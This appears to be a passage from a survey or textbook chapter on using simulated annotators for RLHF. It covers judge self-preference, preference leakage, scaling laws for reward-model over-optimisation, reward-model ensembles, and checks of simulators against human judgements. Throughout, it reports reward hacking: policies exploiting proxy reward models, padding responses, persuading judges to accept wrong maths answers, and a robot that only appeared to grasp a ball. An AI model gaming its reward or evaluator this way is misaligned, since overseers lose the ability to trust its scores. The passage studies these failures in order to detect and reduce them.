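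Using the simulator to choose settings also makes the label counts look smaller than they would be with people, because the reported totals leave out the judgements used to make those choices. An offline run on 200,000 choices produces about 20 saved policies. Testing each one on 1,000 prompts takes 20,000 judgements, as many as the efficient algorithm's entire label budget, and trying different settings takes more. A company working with human raters would have to pay for these judgements or find another way to choose.

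### Judges that favour related models

The simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm that preferred responses from the model they were built on showed self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's high scores for its own answers may be correct. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores with more trustworthy reference judgements. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the ranks the same answer gets from outside judges.

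In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used a similar comparison to test whether judges favour responses from their own model family. They took a large and a small model from each of four families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, so that no judge graded its own responses. Qwen responses received 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges. Across the four families, the advantage from having a judge of the same family averaged 6.7 percentage points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. This advantage remained when the researchers used human labels to account for quality.

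Familiarity may explain much of this advantage. Judges could predict the words in responses from their own family more easily, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This correlation does not prove that familiarity caused the favouritism.

Other evidence suggests that self-preference is not universal. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and traced their apparent self-preference to differences in quality and to two judges that gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good work from bad. After accounting for these, the paper found no significant effect on average, though individual judges varied a great deal.

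In the DeepMind experiments, a fixed preference for Google models should largely cancel out, because both responses in each comparison come from Gemma or from Gemini Nano. But training could make the policy's responses more like text that is familiar to a Gemini-based simulator. The policy's win rate would then rise even if people saw no improvement.

A model can pick up a judge's preferences from the data it is trained on. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on responses written by GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had related and unrelated models judge the students. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its related judge exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. For example, a student with a 60% win rate under its related judge and 40% under the other averages 50%, so its score is 20%.

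| How the student was trained and judged | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model writes the training responses and judges | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's responses | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
| Writer and judge from the same series | 8.9% |
| Writer and judge from the same family but different series | 2.8% |
| Same model chooses between pairs for DPO and judges | 5.2% |

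The last row is the closest to the DeepMind experiments, in which the simulator chooses between responses but doesn't write them. If the win rates average 50%, a score of 5.2% means a win rate of about 52.6% from the related judge and 47.4% from the other. The gap could be larger in an experiment that optimises the policy for longer. The scores also varied between judges. In the basic experiment, the pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage.

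Some of this "leakage" is intended, because the policy should learn the simulator's preferences. But it could distort a comparison between algorithms, since the one that learns those preferences fastest may also learn the simulator's quirks fastest.

### Grading with a different judge

The easiest remedy is to grade the finished policies with a second simulator from another model family. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), a study of which comparisons to label, labeled pairs with one reward model, then graded the policies with both that model and GPT-4. It counts a policy as "hacked" if its score improves with the reward model but falls with GPT-4. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that policies trained with small judges eventually earned very high scores from those judges, while their scores from a much larger judge declined.

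A judge from another model family can still make the same mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a Gemma model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and also judged them during training. In three of five runs, the share of solutions it accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the share of correct answers didn't change significantly. A Qwen judge accepted 35% of wrong answers before this training, and 62% and 64% after it in the two affected runs that the researchers checked. When they made the Qwen judge solve each problem before seeing the proposed solution, it accepted at most 1% of those wrong answers. For questions with known answers, checking the answer is much safer than adding another judge. The 2026 DeepMind experiment used some mathematics and coding prompts, so the researchers could have reported the share of correct answers alongside the win rate.

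Another option is to use human labels to correct the grader, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* did. Li and colleagues collected human choices between responses from GPT-4's students and responses from other models. They compared how often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a student with how often it wrongly favoured the other model, and found a difference of 17.8 points. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts using a held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points. Prompting GPT-4 to avoid bias did not reduce it (18.3 points).

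For an experiment that compares algorithms, the more informative test is to train each algorithm separately with simulators from different families and grade every policy with all of them, as suggested earlier for simulators of different sizes. Four algorithms and two simulators require eight training runs and 16 sets of grades. If the same algorithm comes first even when the grading simulator didn't supply the training labels, the result probably doesn't depend on one simulator's quirks. Averaging the judges' verdicts is less informative because the average depends on which judges are included. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the make-up of their panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel that weighted each family equally.

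People could check the main result of the 2026 experiment by comparing responses from the policy trained on 20,000 efficient choices with responses from the one trained on 200,000 offline choices. If people find the two equally good, each should win about half the time. Collecting 1,000 human choices, far fewer than the offline run used, would measure the win rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. But both policies would have learned from the simulator, so a tie would not show whether 20,000 choices from people could replace 200,000.

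## Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated human

A simulator that supplies both the labels and the grades can also show when over-optimisation begins. At first, the policy's scores usually rise under both the learned reward model and the simulator. If training continues long enough, the learned reward model's scores keep rising while the simulator's level off and then fall, because the policy is exploiting the learned model's mistakes.

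Researchers call the fixed reward model inside the simulator the oracle, or "gold", reward model, and the learner's imitation of it the proxy. Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Measuring it with people would be very expensive, because a researcher needs a separate curve for every proxy and an accurate average score at many stages of training for each curve.

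### The 2022 experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) simulated the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had fitted to their contractors' choices, and treated its scores as the true reward. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses, and this reward model labelled 100,000 pairs by always choosing the response with the higher score, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers fitted proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to 90,000 of the labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N selection or PPO, and recorded the proxy's score and the true score during optimisation.

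One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" highest, scoring it 0.23, while the oracle scored it 0.48. Of 100 responses, the proxy ranked highest one about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the oracle. But with 30,000 responses, the proxy's top choice was a pothole, which the oracle scored slightly higher than the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, so the pattern is clear only in averages over many prompts.

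### Distance from the starting policy

To compare stages of training, the researchers needed a measure of how far the policy had moved. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(new probability / starting probability)

The average is over the new policy's responses, and the logarithm is natural. The KL divergence is zero if training doesn't change the policy. If a policy starts out giving each of two answers half the time, and after training gives the first one 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37.

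For best-of-N selection, Gao and colleagues needed no measurement, because they treated the upper bound log N − (N−1)/N as the exact divergence. With N = 100,

KL = log 100 − 99/100 = 4.605 − 0.99 ≈ 3.6

If a policy wrote only the top 1% of its original responses, each of them would become 100 times as likely, and its KL from the original policy would be log 100, or about 4.6. The KL for best-of-100 is a little lower because its pick falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time.

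KL divergence is a poor way to compare different training methods. Reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-N selection did for the same improvement. Some changes to a policy, such as a new habit of phrasing, increase the divergence without affecting either score.

### Two laws and a worked peak

Gao and colleagues found that the oracle's average score follows simple curves if d is the square root of the KL divergence:

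best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The starting policy scores zero. The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

The researchers chose these formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted well, which is normally a reason for caution. But they chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000 (a KL of about 6), and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (a KL of about 10). The reinforcement learning formula was tested less strictly, because they had already seen the data when they chose it. It also fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

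For best-of-N selection, the score peaks where the slope α − 2βd is zero, so

d = α/(2β) and R = α²/(4β)

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the oracle's score peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL of 4. Reaching that KL takes about 150 responses per prompt. At d = 3, which takes about 22,000 responses, the score falls to 3 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.75, about the same as when choosing from six responses.

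For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 0.5 and β is 0.2, d is about 4.5 and the KL is about 20.

### The effects of size and data

With larger proxies, the oracle's score peaked higher and began to fall only after more optimisation. Small changes in β have a large effect on where the peak falls. In the example above, reducing β from 0.25 to 0.2 raises the peak score only from 1 to 1.25, but moves the peak from about 150 responses to about 1,400.

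More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. There was also weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out labels withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on.

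The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its score peaked at almost the same KL. The comparison covered only these two sizes. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, a standard precaution in PPO, had the same effect on the oracle's score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

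### Why the oracle's score falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall on its own. Suppose the proxy's score is the oracle's score plus independent noise, where the oracle's score and the noise both follow bell curves, with variances of 1 and 0.5. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for high noise. The oracle's score accounts for 1/(1 + 0.5), or two thirds, of any gain on average, so a response that scores 3 points above average on the proxy would be expected to score 2 points above average on the oracle. More optimisation would therefore still always raise the expected oracle score.

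The score falls only if the proxy becomes less reliable as the responses change. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and the extra length doesn't help or makes them worse. Gao and colleagues think that β comes mostly from failures of this kind, and that larger proxies have a smaller β because they score unfamiliar responses more reliably.

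Dubois and colleagues had to add label noise before over-optimisation appeared, whereas Gao and colleagues saw it without any. One possible reason is that many of the proxies Gao and colleagues used were tiny compared with the oracle.

### Using several proxies at once

If over-optimisation comes from a proxy's mistakes, several proxies that make different mistakes should be harder to exploit. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested this with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their oracle was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, which learned from human preferences, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data.

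The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores. Suppose four proxies give response A a score of 2 and the fifth gives it a 7, while all five give response B a 2.5.

| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Averaging lets one mistaken proxy win the argument for A. The other two rules favour B, on which the proxies agree.

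Coste and colleagues ran each experiment with noiseless labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious rules led to no over-optimisation with either set of labels, but averaging led to some when the labels were noisy. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, using an ensemble instead of a single proxy raised the final score given by the oracle by about 30% without noise and 75% with it.

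With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. Four or five proxies were enough for most of the benefit.

These ensembles protect against mistakes that differ from proxy to proxy. All five proxies start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same oracle, so if the oracle has an odd preference, they will probably all learn it. The experiment could not reveal this failure, because the oracle also graded the results.

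### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

Another remedy is to stop before the policy has moved too far, collect labels on its latest responses, and fit a new proxy. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each, the final score should rise by

β × d × log k

With β = 0.2 and d = 5, two stages add 0.69, three add 1.10 and four add 1.39, so each extra stage helps less than the one before. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same throughout and that distances add up.

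Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds, training a policy with 410 million parameters. Each round collected the oracle's preferences on responses to 1,000 instructions. After one round, the score the oracle gave the policy fell below that of the starting policy beyond a KL of about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even beyond that KL. The gains shrank over successive rounds, as the formula suggests, and for most methods they were small after the third. Nothing the researchers tried removed over-optimisation entirely.

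Pooling the labels from every round to fit the new proxy worked best. Much of this advantage probably comes from having more data, since the pooled set is four times as large by the fourth round. When the researchers sampled from all rounds but kept the number of labels constant, the result was only slightly better than using the latest labels alone.

Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was also safest. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, even with a better proxy. A company that notices the problem late may therefore have to discard the policy as well as the reward model.

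### Proxies that write a verdict

Researchers have also applied this design to generative reward models, language models that read two responses and write which is better. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the oracle to train smaller judges and to grade the policies trained with those judges.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is a larger study of this kind, on story writing. Its oracle was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, fitted to 21,000 of the Reddit story pairs from *LitBench*. The oracle agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. Proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained on its labels. They then chose between responses from policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the policies were trained on those choices with online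 DPO. Some proxies gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first.

The reasoning proxies predicted the oracle's labels better than the verdict-only proxies at every size, but they usually trained worse policies. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by a verdict-only proxy reached a higher peak rating from the oracle, though the difference was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings in only five. Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a proxy. A reasoning proxy that agreed with the oracle 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version of the same proxy that agreed 82.3% of the time. As the policy changes, proxies have to judge unfamiliar responses, and accuracy on a fixed set of human-written stories does not measure how well they do this.

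Larger proxies generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the best proxy was the verdict-only one with 14 billion parameters. Policy size seemed to matter more than it did in Gao and colleagues' study. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around training step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. But training steps don't measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point, so the two studies may not conflict.

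The researchers have serious doubts about how far their main result extends. The oracle, proxies and policies all come from the Qwen3 family, and the oracle and the more successful proxies both give verdicts without reasoning. On unfamiliar text, both may rely on preferences inherited from the original Qwen3 models. The verdict-only proxies would then look better partly because they resemble the oracle.

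As a check, Raychev and colleagues had a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare the best responses from the two kinds of training. It preferred the verdict-only response in 17 of 40 cases when the proxies had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The oracle's ratings put the verdict-only policies ahead by 135 and 269 Elo points, which would normally mean about 27 and 33 wins out of 40. The samples are small, and this judge is also a Qwen3 model, but its choices give the main result little support.

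No people judged the stories. When the policy and proxy each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the verdict-only policy's highest-rated outputs began with the same line. A reader might not mind that line in one story but would mind it after reading ten.

### The error the experiment leaves out

A proxy's total error relative to people has two parts. If all three scores are averages over the same responses, on the same scale, then

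proxy − people = (proxy − oracle) + (oracle − people)

All the experiments above measure only the first part. Suppose an optimised policy scores 3 with its proxy, 2 with the oracle and 0.5 with people. The experiment measures the error of 1 between proxy and oracle, but the total error between proxy and people is 2.5. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also point out that people's choices can differ from what they want, as when a robot hand earned approval by only appearing to grasp a ball.

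The second part probably grows with optimisation too. The oracle in the 2022 experiment is a reward model fitted to a limited set of human choices, and Ouyang and colleagues used it as their proxy. If proxies become unreliable on unfamiliar responses, the oracle should too. A proxy trained on the oracle's labels also learns the oracle's mistakes, and then rewards the policy for exploiting them.

In the earlier best-of-N example, the oracle's score was d(1 − 0.25d). If the oracle overrates the selected responses by 0.25d², people's score would be d(1 − 0.5d).

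| Responses per prompt | KL | Oracle's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 0.75 | −1.50 |

People's approval peaks at about six responses. Between 6 and 150, the oracle's score rises while people's approval falls, and an experimenter who stopped at the oracle's peak would have a system that people like no better than the original. The numbers are invented, but people's approval must already be falling at the oracle's peak whenever the oracle's overrating is still growing there, because the oracle's score is flat at that point.

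The gap might grow more slowly if the proxy is too simple to learn the oracle's mistakes. Larger proxies copy the oracle more closely, including its mistakes, so a larger proxy may help less with people than with the oracle.

A second judge can reveal some of the missing error. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), one judge scores responses against a checklist during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family marks the same responses, and the researchers count the items that the first judge accepts and the second rejects. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth either.

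Tests with people support the concern, though none measures both parts of the error along the same training run. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimised a series of policies against one reward model, each more strongly than the last, and had people compare the summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The reward model had learned directly from people, so the experiment shows that over-optimisation happens with human labels, but it included no oracle for comparison.

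The same paper shows how a good reward model can differ consistently from people. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, close to the size of Gao and colleagues' oracle, agreed with labellers nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But when someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Used as an oracle, it would reward some padding that people dislike.

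The most direct example of the second part of the error is AlpacaFarm's PPO policy trained on noisy labels, which simulated judges preferred to the starting model and people did not. Making the oracle very large does not remove the problem. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) deliberately searched for such failures in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, and found many responses that reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters scored highly but human annotators rated worse than ordinary ones.

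## Checking the simulator against people

Measuring how far a simulator is from people requires human judgements, and most experimenters can afford a few thousand at most. They can use these to check, in roughly increasing order of difficulty, whether the simulator agrees with people on single comparisons, varies its choices as people do, reproduces effects already seen with human labels, ranks training methods in the same order as human feedback does, or correctly predicts a human result that nobody has collected yet. Passing the easier checks does not guarantee passing the harder ones. AlpacaFarm is the best case to work through because it tried nearly all of them.

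### Agreement on single comparisons

Dubois and colleagues compared their pool of 13 simulated annotators, without the random flips, with the majority vote of three people. The pool agreed with the majority 65% of the time, a person who had no part in the vote agreed 66% of the time, and a single GPT-4 prompt agreed 68% of the time. The pool's labels cost $12 per thousand, compared with $300 for human labels.

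The simulator may still have been well short of the best possible accuracy, because a single person is not the best predictor of a majority. Suppose that 70% of people prefer response A. The majority of three people will then favour A 78% of the time, so a judge that always picks the more popular response will agree with the majority that often. A fourth person will agree with it only 61% of the time. In AlpacaFarm, a held-out person agrees with the majority 66% of the time, so the best possible judge would agree somewhere between 66% and 83% of the time. As with the earlier ceiling on accuracy, the exact figure depends on how evenly people's disagreement is spread over the pairs.

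A simulator with an agreement rate similar to people's may still make different mistakes. Random mistakes should largely cancel out in a vote, but when four simulated annotators voted, their majority differed from the majority of four people on 38% of comparisons, so voting seems to have removed little of the disagreement. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from chance in the human vote. The researchers set the human figure to zero by definition, so it doesn't show how often a second panel of four people would have contradicted the first.

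The choice of annotators may also have raised the agreement a little. Of 34 crowdworkers, 16 qualified by matching the researchers' own labels on more than 70% of the test questions. The researchers later dropped one annotator who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That person may well have been answering at random, but removing people who disagree with a model raises the average agreement between the model and those who remain.

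Agreement with a majority is also weak evidence about individuals. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of sound responses, only one of which meets a particular user's wishes. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the correct response 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Even this accuracy may overstate how well it can predict an individual's preferences. The judges did not see the user's history, so they could succeed only where that user's wishes overlapped with general preferences. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the responses, and human raters scored the ones that did not meet the user's wishes about half a point lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale.

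### Spread and calibration

A simulator is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people choose each response. To test this, an experimenter can group comparisons by the simulator's probability and count the human choices in each group. With 400 choices in the 70% group, the standard error of the observed share is about 2.3 percentage points.

A cheaper test uses all the comparisons to fit a single number, s:

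log-odds of the human choice = s × (difference between the simulator's scores)

If s is 1, the scores have the right spread. Suppose the simulator predicts 73% when the scores differ by 1, but people choose the favoured response only 62% of the time. Then s is about 0.5, and halving all the scores would correct their overall spread. The simulator could still be overconfident about code and underconfident about poetry, so the test is worth repeating for each kind of prompt. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that researchers who look only at benchmark accuracy may miss calibration problems.

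AlpacaFarm's annotators gave only a choice between responses, so Dubois and colleagues compared how much people and simulated annotators varied and which styles they favoured. People preferred the longer response 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%, which is a very good match. People preferred a response with a list 69% of the time and simulated annotators 63%, so people's preference for lists was about one and a half times as strong on the Bradley–Terry scale.

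### Effects already seen with human labels

A simulator can match people's choices closely and still lead to different training results. In AlpacaFarm, a single GPT-4 prompt matched people's choices closely, but training on its labels did not reproduce the over-optimisation seen with human labels. A pool of simulated annotators with added noise did reproduce it, but the researchers had tuned the noise to do so.

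Other similarities depend less on tuning. Responses grew longer after training on either kind of label. The starting model's responses averaged 278 characters, and choosing the best of 16 raised this to 570. PPO's results peaked after 40 to 80 training steps with both human and simulated labels. These checks are useful but fairly easy to pass. Almost any judge that rates long responses higher would make responses longer, so an experimenter learns more from an effect that some plausible simulators fail to reproduce.

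### The same ranking of methods

To compare rankings, Dubois and colleagues used each method to train one model on simulated labels, which they graded with simulated annotators, and another on human labels, which they graded with people. This tests the whole procedure a researcher would follow. They also graded four existing models both ways, without training them further. All win rates are against OpenAI's Davinci003.

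| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples (starting model) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, before fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

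(Binary FeedME continues fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair.)

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlation is 0.94 for the six systems that the researchers trained themselves. Both figures are high partly because the systems differ so much in quality. Almost any judge would rank GPT-4 above a LLaMA model not trained to follow instructions.

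The sample of methods is also small. Two of the six trained systems learned only from worked examples. The other four learned from preferences, and people and the simulator ranked them in the same order. Two random orderings of four methods would match one time in 24, so this is good but not overwhelming evidence. The researchers did not get human results for two other methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, because both had done badly during development. If the simulator underrates a method, this kind of selection removes it before human results can reveal the mistake.

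People put PPO above ChatGPT by 2.2 points, while the simulator put ChatGPT ahead by 14.6. The human difference could easily be chance, since its standard error is about 2.4 points. But the human and simulated gaps differ by 16.8 points, with a standard error of about 3.4, so chance cannot explain that disagreement.

Dubois and colleagues point out that they asked ChatGPT to keep its responses under 1,000 characters, and that both people and the simulator tend to choose longer responses. This may explain why people ranked a model with seven billion parameters above ChatGPT. It doesn't explain why the simulator's ranking differed, because length influenced the simulator about as much as it influenced people. Self-preference is a more likely cause. Nine of the 13 simulated annotators ran on GPT-4 or ChatGPT, and the pool rated each of these models about nine points higher than people did, while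 rating seven of the other eight systems lower.

The correlation also hides differences in the size of improvements. In simulation, PPO gained 10.1 points over the starting model, close to the 10.8 that people found. Binary FeedME changed by only −0.1 points in simulation, but people found it 6.4 points worse than the starting model. A researcher relying on the simulator would have chosen the best method but missed the damage done by Binary FeedME.

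Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts were relatively simple and single-turn, and that every model they trained started from LLaMA 7B. They compared win rates on their 805 test prompts with win rates on 200 real requests to a public demo, and the two matched closely. But simulated annotators produced both sets of win rates, so the match shows that the test prompts were representative of the demo requests. It doesn't show whether people would have judged the responses the same way.

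### Predicting a human result in advance

A harder test is to write down a prediction before collecting the human labels. It should include a size and a margin, such as "method A will beat method B by 4 to 8 points". An experimenter who has already seen the human result can easily keep adjusting the simulator's prompts or noise until the two match. AlpacaFarm came fairly close to meeting this test, because the researchers developed methods in simulation before training them on human labels, but they had also used human results to design the simulator.

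The test is more informative if a cruder judge would predict a different result. Suppose a new method makes responses shorter and the simulator predicts that people will like them better. A judge that favours length would predict the opposite. If people do prefer the shorter responses, the simulator has captured something beyond length. If they don't, and the experimenter adjusts the simulator to fit, only another new result can test the adjusted version.

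### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the trained policy

Researchers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with good and bad responses. If these scores predicted how well a policy trained with each reward model would perform, an experimenter could pick a simulator without buying human labels. Recent studies suggest the scores predict best-of-N results well but reinforcement learning results poorly.

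In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of which came with one correct response and three wrong ones. They then used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The correlation between the benchmark scores and the best-of-16 results was 0.87.

The results were different with PPO, which the researchers used to train policies with 17 of the reward models. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some of the top-scoring reward models produced much worse ones, apparently because they had started from a different version of Llama than the policy had. Choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score could therefore have led to a poor policy.

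The reward model keeps scoring the same kind of response in best-of-N selection, where the policy never changes, but in reinforcement learning the responses change as the policy does. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy on other models' responses can mislead for this reason, and it instead analyzes accuracy on the prompts used in training.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect can be. They trained two copies of the same Qwen policy, each with a different judge. The judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Both policies earned steadily higher rewards, but on tests of mathematics, coding and general ability, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

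Lai and colleagues suspected that the judge RRM-32B often chose the right response for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points. They had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's written explanation with a reference explanation. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an unsound explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across all the judges they used for training, the quality of the trained policy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the judge's accuracy, but at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of choices that were both correct and soundly explained.

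These correlations rest on about seven judges, four of which the researchers trained. The pattern also has exceptions. Training Qwen3-14B on correct choices alone lowered its share of soundly explained choices from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the resulting policy was slightly better. Checking explanations looks promising, but the evidence is too thin for it to replace human judgements of trained policies. It also can't be done with a standard reward model, which returns only a number.

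A larger reward model may be more robust even when it is only slightly more accurate. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy's responses tended to grow longer, which raised their scores. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response lengths stayed much more stable. The paper found that resistance to this kind of exploitation mattered more than the benchmark score.

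All these studies measured the trained policies with automated tests, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected people's votes on the trained models to find which of 12 reward-model measures best predicted them. The studies also trained policies directly on the judges' verdicts or scores. In the DeepMind experiments, the simulator instead supplies labels to a separate reward model, so its benchmark accuracy could matter more or less than it did in those studies. A low benchmark score is still a good reason to reject a simulator, but a high one doesn't show that it will behave like people during training.

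### When to ask people during training

A simulator can agree with people on ordinary responses but have a fault that matters only after training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Suppose a simulator with this fault agrees with people on 75% of ordinary comparisons, but on only 40% of those that involve a needless apology. If needless apologies appear in 2% of comparisons, overall agreement is 74.3%, and a test of 1,000 comparisons contains only about 20 with the fault. If the policy learns to apologise and that share rises to 60%, agreement drops to 54%.

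Similarly, in AlpacaFarm, the simulated win rate was 7.6 points too low for the starting model but about 4 points too high for the PPO policy trained on the noisy pool's labels. Someone who had corrected the simulator by checking it against people at the start would have added 7.6 points to the trained policy's simulated win rate of 46.8% and expected people to prefer it 54% of the time, but they preferred it 43% of the time.

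Simulators that are equally accurate on familiar data may also differ in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Mahan and colleagues found that judges trained to generate a verdict did no better than standard reward models on data like their training data, but 10 to 45% better on unfamiliar tasks.

People should therefore judge responses from several stages of training. A check at the start gives a baseline. Checks should continue at regular intervals while the simulator's score is rising, because people's approval may already be falling, and past the peak. A policy can change a lot in a few training steps, so it makes sense to space the checks by how far the policy has moved, for example in equal steps of the square root of the KL divergence. Frequent human checks are feasible for a large developer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Anthropic's researchers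 retrained their preference models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), another survey, reports that reward models are less robust at higher rewards, so high-scoring responses deserve extra checking. Disagreement between two reward models can also help identify responses to check, but mostly late in training. Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between this disagreement and the quality of ordinary responses, as scored by an oracle. The correlation was −0.70 for responses from a policy trained to fool one of the reward models.

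Labelling only suspicious responses would make the simulator look worse than it is. An experimenter can avoid this by mixing the suspicious responses with a random sample and weighting the results. If suspicious responses are 10% of the total but get half the labels, each of their labels should get a weight of 0.2, and each of the other labels a weight of 1.8.

### How many human comparisons to collect

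Suppose that an experimenter wants to know whether a new simulator, which agrees with people 70% of the time, is really better than an old one at 65%. A common standard is 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each simulator has its own sample of human-labelled comparisons, the number needed for each is

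n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.70, this comes to about 1,400 comparisons each. Distinguishing 65% from 66%, the two agreement rates in AlpacaFarm, takes about 35,000 each. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for 805 comparisons, or about 30 cents per comparison. At that price, the five-point test would cost about $840 and the one-point test about $21,000.

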